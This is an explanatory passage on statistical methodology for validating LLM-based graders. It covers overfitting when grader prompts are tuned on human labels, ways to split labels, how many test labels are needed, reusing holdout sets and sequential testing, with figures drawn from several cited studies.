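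*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how faithfully a text reproduced given facts. The researchers tuned the grader's prompt with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on 540 human labels. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on those labels but only 0.350 on 108 new ones. A kappa from 108 labels is imprecise, but four other grader configurations with the same prompt agreed with the human labels about equally well on both sets, so harder cases don't explain the drop. Relying on DeepSeek's scores would have made the effect under study look three to four times as large as it did with a better grader.

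*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop for prompts written by an AI agent. On one criterion for a hiring assistant, kappa was 0.820 on the half of the labels used for tuning and 0.377 on the other half, where a rival method reached 0.691. Lu and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting. On two other criteria, their method did best on the unused half, so tuning doesn't always fail this way. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) had already reported that accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher on the examples used for tuning than on test examples.

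The remedy is to divide the labels into parts. Lu and colleagues use one part to analyse errors, a second to choose between prompts and a third for the final test. All judgements on one case should go in the same part, and so should cases that share a source. Han and Kim, for instance, kept all summaries of an article together. No person or model that edits the rubric should see the test part.

Splitting a small set of labels between tuning and testing leaves few for the test. If the running example's team keeps 50 of its 100 labels for the test, the half-width grows to about 10 points. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 of its 30 labelled samples for tuning. On the other 10, average alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and disagreements about completeness fell from seven to five. A couple of verdicts could account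 for much of that gain.

Fresh labels in each round avoid the problem. Kleinkop and colleagues tune on the newest batch of feedback and use the previous batch to choose between candidate prompts. A team that does this can score each new batch with the current prompt before tuning on it, which tests the prompt on labels that didn't shape it. Fresh labelling is also practical if experts see only changed verdicts. Ten edits at 70 labels each take 700 labels, fewer than a single comparison on random judgements. But if none of the ten edits changes agreement, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to. Testing each edit at the 0.5% significance level instead of 5% lowers that chance to about 5% and raises the number of labels per edit from 70 to about 120.

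### How often a team can look at the same labels

If the team can't get fresh labels, it needs a larger test set and rules for how to use it. The next table uses formulas from Renggli and colleagues to show how many labels are needed to test ten versions of a grader, with a 95% chance that none of the measured agreement rates is more than 5 points too high.

| Use of the test labels | Labels needed |
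|---|---|
| One version | 600 |
| Ten versions, developers learn no results | 1,060 |
| Ten versions, developers learn "pass" or "fail" each time | 1,990 |
| Ten versions, a new set for each | 10,600 |

These formulas allow for the worst case, so the figures are higher than those given earlier for a single agreement rate. The differences between rows matter more than the figures themselves. The third row is higher than the second because each answer can influence the next edit. Ten answers of "pass" or "fail" allow 1,024 histories, and the labels have to be reliable in all of them. Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise in which developers learn the result each time, but the team replaces the test set as soon as one version passes. This needs only 1,060 labels, because every edit on a given set follows an unbroken run of failures. The team can then use the old set for tuning.

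Ordinary reuse of a test set has often done less harm than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. One reason, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that successive models make similar predictions. Successive versions of a grader should too.

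Reusing test labels may be riskier with a rubric, because teams are likely to check agreement on every criterion. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the test set needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by the number of submissions. They also attacked four benchmarks with thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback. When the attacker saw the overall score only for submissions that set a new record, the gap between scores on reused and fresh test data averaged 4.1 points. When it saw results by task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the gap was 8.4 points. These attacks were deliberate, and it is unclear how often normal development causes the same problem. A cautious team can study individual criteria on the tuning labels and take only an overall "pass" or "fail" from the test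 labels until the final version.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout" that limits how much each check reveals about the test data. It reports the figure from the tuning data if the test data give nearly the same one. Otherwise it reports the test figure with random noise added. The method suits test sets with thousands of labels. With 100 labels, each label moves the agreement rate by one percentage point, so the noise needed to hide one label's effect would be as large as the differences the team wants to detect.

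A sequential test lets the team check the result for one fixed edit as the labels come in. If the team instead runs an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it has a 14% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each point brings this back to 5%. The comparison that took 70 changed verdicts may then take up to 86, though it will often end sooner if the edit helped. The 5% rate no longer holds if the team edits the grader between checks.
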